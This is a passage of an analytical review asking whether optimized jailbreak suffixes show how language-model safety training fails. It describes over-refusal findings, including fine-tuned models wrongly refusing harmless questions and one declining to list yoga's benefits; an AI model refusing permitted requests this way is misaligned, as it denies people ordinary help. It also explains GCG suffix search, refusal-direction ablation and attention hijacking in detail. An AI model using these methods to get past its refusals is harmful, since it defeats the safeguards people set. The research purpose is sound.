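# Whether Optimized Jailbreak Prompts Reveal How Language Model Safety Training Fails

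## What optimized jailbreak suffixes are and what would make them diagnostic

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. People write many jailbreaks by hand, for example by giving the model a role to play or placing the request in a story. An adversarial suffix is a short string that an automated search adds to the end of a harmful request and changes piece by piece until the model complies. The suffix is usually gibberish, but some searches accept only fluent or meaningful text, so their suffixes are readable.

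Optimized jailbreak suffixes prove that safety training can fail, but researchers disagree about whether they also show why it fails. A suffix might switch off whatever produces refusals inside the model, in which case analyzing it would teach us something about safety training. It might also work only because of a quirk in one model's weights that a long search happened to find.

### How a chat model learns to refuse

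A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After training on a very large body of text, a model can continue a document but does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model at this stage that is asked for the capital of France and continues with questions about other capitals. Developers later train the model to act as an assistant, which includes refusing some requests.

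Supervised fine-tuning usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to predict those replies token by token. For a harmful prompt, the good reply is a refusal. In the recipe from *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), harmful prompts with refusals supplied only 4.2% of the fine-tuning signal.

Preference optimization then works on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one better than the other. In the recipe of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply people prefer, and reinforcement learning then pushes the chat model towards replies with a high predicted reward. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and its training minimizes

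−log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss shrinks as the better reply pulls ahead of the worse one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a shortcut that trains the chat model on the pairs directly, without reinforcement learning. To teach refusal by either route, developers mark a refusal as the better reply and a compliant answer as the worse. Details of the pairs matter. The developers behind the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) had their model write its own refusals, because training towards human-written ones made it refuse too often and forget other skills.

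Fine-tuning and preference optimization seem to teach different things. In a study of Hausa, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), fine-tuning improved how fluently a model refused, while preference optimization improved its choice of when to refuse. After preference optimization, the model still refused every harmful test prompt and wrongly refused 11% of harmless ones, but its refusals were poorly worded. The study covers only one language and one set of models, though the data in *How I Aligned Your Model* fit the pattern. Most harmful prompts there yielded no preference pair because the fine-tuned model never complied with them. Harmful prompts supplied 1,758 pairs, compared with 14,909 from short benign requests.

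A persistent drawback of this training is over-refusal, in which a model wrongly refuses harmless requests. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three open models in several ways and measured both jailbreak success and over-refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning cut the success rate of one set of jailbreak prompts from 65.5% to 34.3%, but raised refusals of harmless but suspicious-looking questions from 6.0% to 59.6%. A preference method did better than fine-tuning on both measures, with 1.2% jailbreak success and 34.4% over-refusal. It used a different and smaller set of prompts, so the gap may not be due to the method alone.

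### Where a refusal takes shape inside the model

Current language models are transformers, which keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The list starts as a fixed code for the token, and every layer adds to it. Each layer has one part that processes each token separately and another, called attention, that brings in information from earlier tokens, weighting each by a score. A token can affect what the model computes at later tokens only through attention, so a suffix has to act through it.

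Chat software wraps a user's message in fixed formatting tokens that mark who is speaking, as Lambert explains. The last few of these chat template tokens come between the user's message and the model's reply, and mark where the reply begins. An adversarial suffix ends the user's message, so it comes immediately before them. The model generates the first token of its reply from the residual stream at the last of these tokens, so they are a natural place to look for the decision to refuse.

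Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there. They ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, recorded the residual stream at the chat template tokens, and averaged each group. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

Directional ablation removes whatever part of an activation x points along r. With r first rescaled to length 1, the formula is

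x′ = x − (x·r)r,

where x·r is the dot product, which measures how far x extends in the direction r.

A two-dimensional example shows what ablation does. Suppose the harmful average is (5, 6) and the harmless average is (2, 2). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the rescaled direction is (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average, the dot product with this direction is 5 × 0.6 + 6 × 0.8 = 7.8, and subtracting 7.8 times (0.6, 0.8) from (5, 6) leaves (0.32, −0.24). For the harmless average, the dot product is 2.8, and subtracting 2.8 times (0.6, 0.8) from (2, 2) also leaves (0.32, −0.24). The two averages are now the same because ablation removes everything along this direction, and it leaves everything at right angles to it unchanged. Real residual streams have thousands of dimensions, so removing one direction removes very little else.

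Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction at every layer and token in 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga. The researchers chose the direction from candidates at each layer and template position because it best switched refusal off and on with little other change, so its effect on refusal is partly a result of that selection. They also leave open what the direction represents, which might be "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal itself. They examined one adversarial suffix in one small model and found that the suffix suppressed this direction.

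### How the search finds a suffix

Most of the suffixes in this literature come from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or GCG, the method of Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The obvious goal for such a search would be a complete harmful answer, but there are many possible answers to any request, and fixing one of them would tie the suffix to that request. GCG aims only at the opening words of compliance, such as "Sure, here is", followed by a restatement of the request. This opening is the affirmative target. The search minimizes its negative log-probability:

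L(suffix) = −log p(target | request + suffix).

The probability of the target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a target had three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, its probability would be 0.18 and the loss about 1.71. A change to the suffix that raised the middle probability to 0.8 would double the target's probability and lower the loss to about 1.02.

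Minimizing this loss is difficult because tokens are discrete, so a program can't adjust them gradually as it can the brightness of a pixel. GCG first computes a gradient to estimate how the loss would change if it replaced the token at each position in the suffix with another. These estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a token is a large one, so GCG uses them only to list promising swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of those swaps to compute their actual losses, keeps the best one, and repeats the process from the new suffix.

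The target restates the request to keep the reply on topic. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix could otherwise make "Sure" very likely by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, so a suffix that secures an affirmative opening gets past most of it. Safety-trained models open their refusals with stock phrases. Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the harmful instructions in one benchmark. Llama-2-7B without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same instructions, but only 2.1% when the researchers forced its replies to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore look safe by learning only to open with a refusal, and training gives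 it little reason to learn more. Human writers do not produce training examples that begin to comply and then stop, and a model that always opens with a refusal rarely produces the harmful text that reinforcement learning could penalize.

This account is plausible, but it does not follow from how the search works. The loss does not refer to harm, refusal or the model's internals, so GCG will use any route to "Sure, here is", including the refusal direction, a habit learned from ordinary text or a quirk of the weights. The finished string does not show which route it uses. Success also depends on the quality of the search. AutoPrompt, an older method, fixes in advance which position to change at each step, whereas GCG compares changes across all positions. With the same number of trial runs per step, Zou and colleagues report that a GCG suffix worked on 84% of new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat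 and an AutoPrompt suffix on 35%. Because the model was the same, an attack's low success rate cannot by itself show that a weakness is absent.

### Success, universality and transfer

All such figures are attack success rates, meaning the share of harmful requests that a judge scores as answered. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) uses a crude judge, which counts an attack as a success if the reply contains none of a list of stock phrases, such as "I'm sorry", "illegal" and "OpenAI". This rule can count nonsense as a success, and it counts a full set of harmful instructions as a failure if they include the word "illegal". Later work mostly uses trained classifiers. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) uses one that grades each reply from 0 to 1, and counts grades of 0.65 or more as successes,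 0.35 or less as failures, and the rest as borderline. Rates from studies with different judges are not directly comparable.

Universality is the range of requests on which one suffix works within one model. In 2019, researchers found universal strings, then called triggers, for earlier language models. Zou and colleagues sought universality by optimizing a suffix on the summed loss over 25 harmful requests, and the result worked on 98 of 100 new requests to Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. Universality can also appear when the search targets only one request. Ben-Tov and colleagues made 1,200 suffixes this way for the small model Gemma2-2B and tried them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20–60%. The same search method produced all these suffixes, so an account of how suffixes work should explain why some work on many more requests than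 others.

Transfer is the success of a suffix on something it was not optimized for. That may be a new request to the same model, in which case transfer overlaps with universality, or a different model. Transfer between models made the 2023 paper famous. Zou and colleagues optimized suffixes using the weights of open models, then tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they could not inspect. On 388 requests, a suffix optimized on Vicuna and a second family of open models succeeded 47.4% of the time against GPT-3.5 and 29.1% against GPT-4. The better-known figures, 86.6% and 46.9%, count a request as answered if any one of several suffixes worked. Without a suffix, the rates were 1.8% and 8.0%, respectively. The success rate against Claude 2 was at most 2.1%. (Other passages of the same paper have slightly different totals.) The researchers suggested that transfer may have been uneven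 because Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT, which made it partly a copy of one of the models under attack. All of these systems are long out of date, and later work has cast doubt on how broadly suffixes transfer. The claim still matters here because if one gibberish string defeats models from different companies, the models presumably share something.

### Bugs or features

Computer vision researchers had this argument first, about adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier name the wrong object. Many such images fool several classifiers at once. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the changes alter "non-robust features", real but fragile patterns in the data that help to classify ordinary images although people cannot see them. They perturbed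 training images until a classifier took each for some other class, relabelled the images with that wrong class, and trained a new classifier on them. It did well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the perturbations must have carried useful information. Shared features would also explain why adversarial examples transfer between classifiers. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, changed the search to avoid perturbations that fooled other classifiers. His examples still fooled their target 98.6% of the time but transferred in only 0.8% of cases, against 52.1% for the standard method, and a classifier trained on them learned nothing useful about ordinary images. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that they had never denied that bugs exist, and that the failure of these examples to transfer strengthened the link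 between transfer and features. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, then found that non-robust features lose most of their value when a network learns without labels, which made them look more like shortcuts peculiar to one way of training. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still saw no consensus. They attribute adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so that the features interfere with one another. In toy models, they could raise or lower vulnerability by changing the amount of superposition.

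In that dispute, the standard search method found features and a modified one found bugs in the same classifier, so the answer depended partly on the method. There is no reason to expect language models to be simpler. It is therefore more useful to ask what evidence would settle the question for a given suffix and a given explanation than to ask whether suffixes in general are bugs or features.

### Four tests of a diagnostic claim

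A suffix is diagnostic if explaining why it works identifies a flaw in safety training that exists independently of the suffix. Four tests separate such explanations from ones that are merely plausible, but each test can mislead in a different way.

If suffixes work through a proposed mechanism, blocking it should make successful attacks fail, and restoring it should make failed attacks succeed. Ben-Tov and colleagues apply both halves of this intervention test. They cut the attention from the suffix to the chat template tokens, and in other runs they use activation patching, which copies activations at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one. A correlation between a suffix and some internal change does not pass the test, since the change may be a by-product of compliance. An intervention that breaks the model does not pass either, because a broken model gives no harmful answers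 whether or not suffixes use the mechanism. Evidence that a mechanism can produce compliance is also not enough, because suffixes may not use it. For example, ablating the refusal direction makes a model comply, but that alone does not establish how any suffix does so.

The control test is whether strings that do not jailbreak the model lack the effect. Any long string after a request changes attention and activations somewhat, and odd strings may change them a lot. Arditi and colleagues compared their suffix with random ones of the same length. Ben-Tov and colleagues included irrelevant facts, style instructions, hand-written jailbreaks and, most usefully, failed GCG suffixes in their comparison. A failed suffix comes from the same search and looks just as strange as a successful one, so a difference between the two is hard to attribute to strangeness.

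An explanation can pass both of these tests and still be true of only one string in one model. The generality test therefore checks for the same weakness under other prompts and in other models. Transfer of the suffix is evidence of generality, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. Two models might share a flaw that different strings trigger, and a string might transfer only because one model learned from the other's output. Nguyen and colleagues also found that different training methods gave the same base model different refusal directions, so what we learn from a suffix about one model's refusals may not hold for another model trained from the same base.

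Finally, the explanation should be useful, meaning that it should predict which prompts or models will fail before anyone tries them, or point to a repair that works. Qi and colleagues reasoned that if safety training reaches only the first few tokens of a reply, then training on replies that begin harmfully and turn into refusals should help. They report that it often did, against several kinds of attack. A repair that works this broadly is better evidence for an explanation than a filter that catches gibberish, which anyone could build without knowing why gibberish works. Tests of a repair should also measure over-refusal, because a model that refuses everything resists every suffix without confirming any theory of how suffixes succeed.

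## The view that suffixes expose the internal mechanism of refusal

Some researchers think they can trace how a suffix succeeds. On their account, attention normally carries information about a harmful request to the chat template tokens, where it strengthens the refusal direction and leads the model to refuse. A successful suffix captures much of that attention, so less information about the request reaches the template tokens, the refusal direction stays weak, and the model begins its reply by complying.

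If this account is correct, suffixes reveal a specific flaw in safety training: refusal depends on what a few formatting tokens pick up just before the reply begins. The account can also be tested, because it predicts that cutting the route from the suffix to those tokens should stop attacks that would otherwise work, and that suffixes that capture more of the tokens' attention should work on more requests.

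### One suffix in a small model

Arditi and colleagues had shown that a model complies when they remove its refusal direction, and they then tested whether adding a suffix to the prompt has the same effect. They used 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B Chat refused and one GCG suffix that worked well against the model. They ran the model on each instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix, and with a new random string of the same length as the suffix. In each run, they used cosine similarity to measure how closely the residual stream at the last token before the reply aligned with the refusal direction. The similarity was high for the instructions alone and stayed high with random strings, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless instructions.

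Arditi and colleagues then looked for the source of the drop. Each layer has several attention "heads". Each head has its own weights over the earlier tokens and adds its output to the residual stream. Because the outputs add up, a head's contribution to refusal is the dot product of its output with the refusal direction. With the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example, a head that adds (2, 1) contributes 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.0, while a head that adds (2, −1.5) contributes nothing. The researchers picked the eight heads that contributed most on harmful instructions. These heads normally attend to the instruction, but with the adversarial suffix in place, their attention moved to the suffix and their contributions fell sharply. Random strings had a much weaker effect.

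All of this evidence fits the proposed route, but it is correlational. The random strings show that not just any text after the request has this effect. The refusal direction could still, however, be weak merely because the model is about to comply, as it is with harmless instructions. Ruling this out would require restoring the refusal direction with the suffix still in place and checking whether the refusals return.

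Arditi and colleagues analyzed an unusually effective suffix, and others may have worked in a different way. They ran GCG 100 times, each time on a different harmful request, and found one suffix that worked across a wide range of requests. They write that they wanted to study more suffixes and models, but had difficulty finding suffixes that were universal across prompts and transferable across models.

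### Cutting the route and restoring it

Ben-Tov and colleagues addressed both problems by studying many suffixes and intervening in the model. Their 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B included many failures as well as successes.

The suffix comes after the request, and attention brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the suffix cannot change what the model computes at the request's tokens, including any representation of the request's harmfulness. The suffix can affect the reply in only two ways. It can change the activations at the chat template tokens that follow it, and so the first word of the reply, or it can affect later words directly, as the model attends to the suffix while writing them.

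To find out which of these matters, Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout to block the path from the suffix to the chat template tokens, and attacks that had worked stopped working. Part of this result is unavoidable, since a suffix that cannot reach the template tokens cannot influence the first word of the reply, and the model will open as it would have without the suffix. The more informative result is that the attacks did not recover afterwards. The model could still attend to the suffix at every later word, but by then the reply had begun as a refusal. The researchers call the mechanism shallow because the suffix takes effect in the last few tokens before the reply.

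Activation patching tests the other half of the claim. When the template activations in failed attacks were replaced with those from a successful run, the attacks often succeeded, even though the prompt text was unchanged. This is strong evidence about where compliance is determined but much weaker evidence about how the suffix causes it, because copying the activations also copies the decision to comply. The same result would follow from any account in which that decision is made before the model starts to write.

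Together, the two experiments show where suffixes act on Gemma2-2B, and they are consistent with Qi and colleagues' argument that safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply. They do not show what distinguishes a successful suffix from a failed one at that point, since both can send information to the template tokens.

### How much of the attention output comes from the suffix

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured how much of what the template tokens receive comes from the suffix. In each attention head, an earlier token contributes its attention weight multiplied by a vector that the model computes from that token. The researchers measured these contributions instead of just adding up attention weights, because a token with a large weight can still contribute little if its vector is short or other contributions cancel it.

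Let a be the total output of attention at a template token in one layer, and let c be the part of that output that comes from the suffix, summed over all its tokens and all heads. The dominance score of the suffix is

D = (c · a) / (a · a).

The score measures how far the suffix's part extends in the direction of the total, as a fraction of the total's length. Suppose the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (1, 1) and the remaining tokens (0, 1). The total a is (4, 3), so a · a is 25. The suffix's dot product with the total is 3 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 15, which gives a dominance of 15/25 = 0.60. The request scores 7/25 = 0.28 and the remaining tokens 3/25 = 0.12. The scores always sum to 1, but a part that points against the total has a negative score, and another part can then score above 1.

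By this measure, successful GCG suffixes dominated what the template tokens received far more than the hand-written jailbreaks and harmless additions in the comparison did. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this attention hijacking. Because the scores sum to 1, a suffix with a very high score leaves the rest of the prompt, including the harmful request, with little net influence on those tokens.

This may also explain universality. If the suffix supplies nearly everything that the template tokens receive, the request before it should matter less, and the same suffix should work on many requests. Across suffixes, the strength of hijacking had a correlation of 0.55 with universality, which is substantial for a measure that ignores what a suffix contains. However, hijacking accounts for only about 30% of the variation in universality (0.55² ≈ 0.30).

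The correlation could also arise if some third property made suffixes both dominant and universal, so the researchers varied the amount of hijacking and measured the effect on success. In one experiment, they altered the search to favour suffixes with high dominance, and the resulting suffixes worked on more requests. This is better causal evidence than the correlation, although the altered search may also have changed other properties of the suffixes.

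The opposite experiment is stronger evidence because it leaves the suffix unchanged. Ben-Tov and colleagues changed the model's computation to scale down the strongest contributions to the chat template tokens. Attack success fell from about 60% to between 9% and 24%, depending on the setting. Scores on tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 points, so the change had not simply broken the model. Most of the successful attacks evidently relied on hijacking. Between 15% and 40% of the successful attacks still worked, perhaps because the suppression was incomplete or because some suffixes work in another way. The experiment does not show that the altered model is safe, since a new search against it might find suffixes that hijack less.

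Ben-Tov and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Dominance measures the size of a contribution, not its content, so a suffix with a high score might be adding a signal to comply, removing a signal to refuse, or adding noise that obscures the request. The score also leaves out the MLP, the part of each layer that processes tokens separately and transforms the information attention brings in. Most of the analysis concerns one model with 2 billion parameters, which is small by 2025 standards.

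### Slipping, sinks and hijacking

Other researchers have described the same kind of attack in different terms. Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, looked at the request instead of the suffix. They measured the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the harmful request, and divided it by the attention the same request gets when it stands alone:

attention rate = attention to the request with the jailbreak / attention to the request without it.

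The rate is the share of attention the request gets with a suffix divided by the share it gets on its own, so a drop from 0.50 to 0.15 gives a rate of 0.3. Hu and colleagues ran GCG on 100 harmful requests against four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the rate fell in all four as the search progressed. In Gemma2-9B, the median rate over all heads and layers fell from about 0.8 to about 0.3.

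Some fall is inevitable because the attention weights from any one token sum to 1, so anything added to a prompt takes attention from the rest of it. This is presumably why the rate was already below 1 at the start of the search. But the suffix stayed the same length during the search, so the further fall must have come from its wording. The result therefore usefully extends the one-suffix study by Arditi and colleagues, who saw the same shift in eight heads of a much smaller model.

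Hu and colleagues also claim that slipping is universal across jailbreaks, but their evidence for this is weaker. They studied AutoDAN, a search that produces readable prompts, and many-shot jailbreaks, which fill the prompt with sample conversations in which an assistant complies. Because it is hard to follow such prompts from failure to success, they worked backwards, replacing part of the finished jailbreak with the letter "x" and then gradually restoring the text. As they restored it, the jailbreaks succeeded more often and attention to the request fell. But any meaningful text probably attracts more attention than a row of x's. Without a comparison that restored equally meaningful but harmless text, we cannot tell how much of the slipping has to do with jailbreaking.

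The same paper uses this idea in a defence called attention sharpening, which exaggerates the differences between attention weights while keeping the total attention to the prompt constant. At one setting, it squares the weights and rescales them. If a token in the request has a weight of 0.6 and a token in the suffix has 0.4, the weights become about 0.69 and 0.31. But if the starting weights are reversed, the suffix gains by the same amount. Hu and colleagues recognize this and suggest that sharpening helps either way, because a model that attends even less to the request may write something harmless and off-topic. That may be good for safety, but it makes the defence's success poor evidence for the theory, since the defence could work by restoring attention to the request or by reducing it further.

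*Logicbreaks* (2024) provides a more demanding test, which does not involve harmful requests. It models a prompt as a set of if-then rules, such as recipes for making one item from another, and a jailbreak as text that makes the model ignore a rule. The theory predicted that a successful attack would draw attention away from the rule it suppresses. When the researchers ran GCG against models that had to follow such rules, attention to the suppressed rule did fall in several layers. A hand-written instruction to ignore what came before had a similar effect in larger models. Because the prediction was made in advance, this result deserves more weight than a pattern found afterwards. It also suggests that losing attention is a common way for language models to disregard any instruction, including those unrelated to safety. If so, a suffix may expose a general weakness in how transformers follow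 instructions, which affects safety training but is not caused by it.

*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a study for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, connects suffixes to attention sinks, a known feature of transformers. These are tokens that receive a great deal of attention without being important to the meaning of the text. The most common sink is the first token of the prompt, and Gu, Pang and colleagues found it in language models of all kinds, including small ones. Punctuation marks can also become sinks, depending on the prompt. *Attention Sinks* reports that, in ordinary text, sinks are important to a model's performance and mark groups of tokens with a common direction in the residual stream.

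Tokens in adversarial suffixes tend to become sinks, which might help to explain why suffixes look so odd. A search over all tokens would favour punctuation and fragments of code over meaningful words if they attract attention better. The ICML study again tested interventions in both directions. Attenuating the influence of the suffix's sinks reduced attack success by up to 84%, and amplifying it increased attack success. The 84% is presumably relative, so an attack with a 50% success rate would drop to 8%. The study also connects the effect to the refusal direction, which the dominance score does not do. According to the study, the sinks introduce small changes along that direction, and these add up from layer to layer until the residual stream no longer points clearly towards refusal. These results held for several models and several kinds of suffix attack.

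Slipping, hijacking and sinks probably overlap, but they are different quantities, and one can change without the others. Attention that leaves the request must move to other tokens, and in the experiment of Arditi and colleagues it moved to the suffix. But a long harmless paragraph after a request would lower the attention rate without necessarily dominating what the template tokens receive. A sink with a large attention weight and a short vector would also lower the rate while contributing very little. No one has yet measured all three quantities on the same suffixes in the same model, which would be the obvious way to test whether they are the same thing.

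Suffixes could reveal different flaws in safety training, depending on how they work. They may crowd out the request, so that evidence of harm never reaches the template tokens. In that case, the flaw is that refusal depends on sustained attention to the request, and any sufficiently distracting text should be dangerous. Alternatively, suffixes may add a signal that counteracts refusal. The flaw would then lie in how certain tokens write to the residual stream, and distraction alone should have little effect.

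Attention knockout cannot show whether a suffix contributes something of its own or only draws attention away from the request. In its usual form, the attention that the suffix loses goes to the remaining tokens, including the request, so both effects are removed at once. Ben-Tov and colleagues scaled the suffix's contributions down instead, which is a better test because it does not by itself give the request more attention. Attacks still mostly failed. Together with the changes along the refusal direction in the ICML study, this suggests that suffixes do more than distract. The evidence is only suggestive, because scaling down the suffix also makes the request's contribution relatively larger.

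### Whether everything runs through the refusal direction

In the last step of the proposed route, the suffix weakens the refusal direction. If suffixes worked only by weakening this direction, removing it outright should work at least as often as any suffix, because a suffix can only weaken it indirectly. Arditi and colleagues report figures that allow a rough check. They removed the direction by editing the models' weights, which is mathematically equivalent to ablating it in every run, and compared the results with GCG suffixes optimized separately for each request.

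The prediction holds for two Qwen models but not for Llama-2. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, removing the direction succeeded on 79.2% of harmful requests and the suffixes succeeded on 79.5%. On the 14-billion-parameter model, the rates were 84.3% and 83.5%. On Llama-2, removal succeeded 22.6% of the time and the suffixes 34.5% with 7 billion parameters, and the rates were 4.4% and 36.0% with 70 billion.

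These tests included each model's default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. Llama-2's prompt contains lengthy safety instructions, and without it, removing the refusal direction from the 7-billion-parameter model succeeded 79.9% of the time. The same prompt made little difference when the researchers gave it to the Qwen models, so its wording does not fully explain the effect, though the instructions may make Llama-2 refuse in a way that does not depend on the refusal direction. Suffixes against Llama-2 often succeeded where removing the direction did not. Either they do more than weaken the direction, or the single direction that the researchers extracted captures only part of how Llama-2 refuses when it has a system prompt.

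Refusing a request is different from representing it as harmful. Arditi and colleagues point out that earlier work had found a direction for harmfulness that suffixes barely changed, whereas their own refusal direction almost vanished. The two findings are compatible if the model still represents the request as harmful but this no longer triggers a refusal, as one would expect when an attack cannot alter anything at the request itself. This favours the mechanistic view, because it places the failure between recognition and refusal. Results therefore also depend on which direction researchers measure, including in studies of transfer. *Towards Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2026), for example, relates transfer to how far a suffix pushes activations away from the refusal direction.

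### Using the search itself as a probe

All the experiments so far examine what finished suffixes do inside a model. In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026), three researchers at Harvard, experimented with the search for suffixes instead. They replaced GCG's affirmative target with the goal of weakening the refusal direction, and varied where in the model the search had to weaken it. One version targeted only the most influential layer and token position, another targeted every layer and position at once, and others fell in between.

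Each version is in effect a hypothesis about where in the model refusal is produced. If it is produced at one site, a search aimed at that site should work well, and a search that also tries to change hundreds of other activations should spend computation on changes that don't help. If refusal is spread through the model, suppressing it at one site should leave it intact elsewhere, so the global search should work better.

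Two abstracts, evidently from the same project, draw opposite conclusions about how models represent safety. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* reports that global suppression works better than suppression at a single site, and infers that safety representations are distributed. *Accelerating Adversarial Suffix Optimization via Continuous Relaxation and Activation-Guided Objectives*, an ICLR 2026 abstract, reports the opposite result and describes safety representations as "causally localized". Much of the rest of the two abstracts is identical.

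*Improving GCG* (Kehe, Cakar and Guan, 2025), an earlier course paper, helps to explain the reversal. It reports results in the same order as the ICLR abstract. Both the course paper and the later paper used Llama-2-7B-Chat, the same family of objectives and the same number of search steps. They also both scored replies by the absence of stock refusal phrases and by two harmful-content classifiers, Llama Guard and HarmBench. The table gives the share of harmful prompts that each scoring method counted as a success.

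| Method | No refusal phrase, 2025 | No refusal phrase, 2026 | Llama Guard, 2025 | Llama Guard, 2026 | HarmBench, 2025 | HarmBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary GCG | 76% | 76% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Single site | 82% | 84% | 4% | 6% | 6% | 4% |
| All sites | 75% | 91% | 0% | 9% | 0% | 1% |
| Refusal direction removed | 98% | 98% | 50% | 54% | 56% | 62% |

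The main change the researchers describe is in the prompts they used for the search. In 2025 they optimized the new suffixes on harmful prompts from the dataset behind the refusal-direction work, but ran ordinary GCG on a different dataset, AdvBench. In 2026 they used AdvBench for both, which makes the comparison fairer. The score for a single site hardly changed, but the score for all sites rose from 75% to 91% by the phrase test and overtook the single-site score.

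The location of refusal within Llama-2-7B-Chat cannot depend on which prompts are later used to search for a suffix. If the new prompts caused the reversal, the ranking of the objectives reflects how well each one suits a set of prompts, and we cannot infer the location of refusal from it. Otherwise, the most likely explanation is chance, since each score comes from one suffix per objective and another run of the search might have produced a different order.

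The results also depend on the judge. The phrase test counted 39% of replies as successes when there was no suffix, but neither classifier found any of those replies harmful. The single site still scored higher on the HarmBench classifier in 2026, by 4% to 1%. These gaps are too small to interpret, because the HarmBench score for removing the refusal direction, which involves no suffix or search, rose by 6 points between the two papers.

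Most of the global search's apparent successes were replies that avoided the stock phrases without giving a harmful answer, so the 91% does not show that the search switched refusal off. Neither classifier rated more than 9% of the replies harmful, compared with more than half when the researchers removed the refusal direction directly. Kehe and colleagues also compared the model's activations under each suffix with its activations after they had removed that direction. The suffixes changed so much else that they left the model further from that state than it had been with no suffix. Some of this difference is unavoidable because a suffix adds text to the prompt, but the result still shows that a suffix is a crude way to change one direction.

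Cakar and colleagues mention another reason the global search might do better. Its goal covers every layer and position, which gives the search more information at each step about which tokens to try, so it could find better suffixes even if refusal depended on a single site. Any attempt to infer a mechanism from how well an attack performs faces the same difficulty, because performance depends on the search as well as on the model.

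The researchers' faster version of the search succeeded against 58% of prompts to the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, 34% to the 4-billion version and none to the 12-billion version, judging success by the absence of refusal phrases. They suggest that larger models may represent refusal in a more distributed way. But they aimed this search at the ordinary affirmative opening, did not measure the refusal direction and used limited computing, so larger models might equally have the same mechanism and be harder to search.

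Direct intervention is a better way to locate refusal because it needs no search. Arditi and colleagues caused refusals by adding the refusal direction at a single layer, but stopped them by removing it at every layer. Their experiments show that intervening at one layer is enough to start a refusal, but not whether it is enough to stop one. Removing the direction at one site at a time, and then at growing sets of sites, would answer the question the competing searches were meant to settle.

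## The view that suffixes carry features learned from ordinary data

Some researchers think a suffix that looks like gibberish to people can activate features, which are patterns the model learned from ordinary text and uses in ordinary replies, such as a habit of answering in numbered points. On this view, if the feature is strong enough, it outweighs the training to refuse. This extends the "features" side of the dispute over adversarial images to language models.

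If this view is right, safety training can fail because refusal is one of many learned behaviours, and the others can override it. Suffixes built entirely from harmless data should then sometimes jailbreak a model, and suffixes found by a jailbreak search should also have a recognizable effect on harmless requests.

### Triggers near meaningful text

Subhash, Bialas and colleagues made an early version of the argument in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023). They studied GPT-2, a small model without safety training, and a trigger that other researchers had optimized to make it write racist text. They represented the trigger and several groups of sentences by averaging the model's final-layer vectors over the tokens, then compressed these 768-dimensional averages with the algorithm UMAP. The trigger was close to racist sentences, including some that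 had not been used in the search for it, and further from other groups, such as sentences about climate change. The researchers suggested that GPT-2 processes the trigger as if it were a meaningful racist prompt, even though it looks like nonsense to people.

But the trigger ended in an ordinary word for a racial group, and much of its effect depended on that word. When the researchers tried all 24 orders of the trigger's four words, only six produced coherent racist text, and the word came last in five of them. They also tested a trigger against vaccination and one for the flat-Earth theory, both of which contained words about their topics. These triggers lay close to sentences on both sides of the issue, so closeness seems to reflect topic at least as much as opinion. Subhash and colleagues warn that compressing the vectors may give an incomplete picture.

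GPT-2 had no refusals to overcome, so a trigger only had to set the topic. In a jailbreak, the request already sets the topic, and the suffix has to overcome the model's refusal.

### What models can read in gibberish

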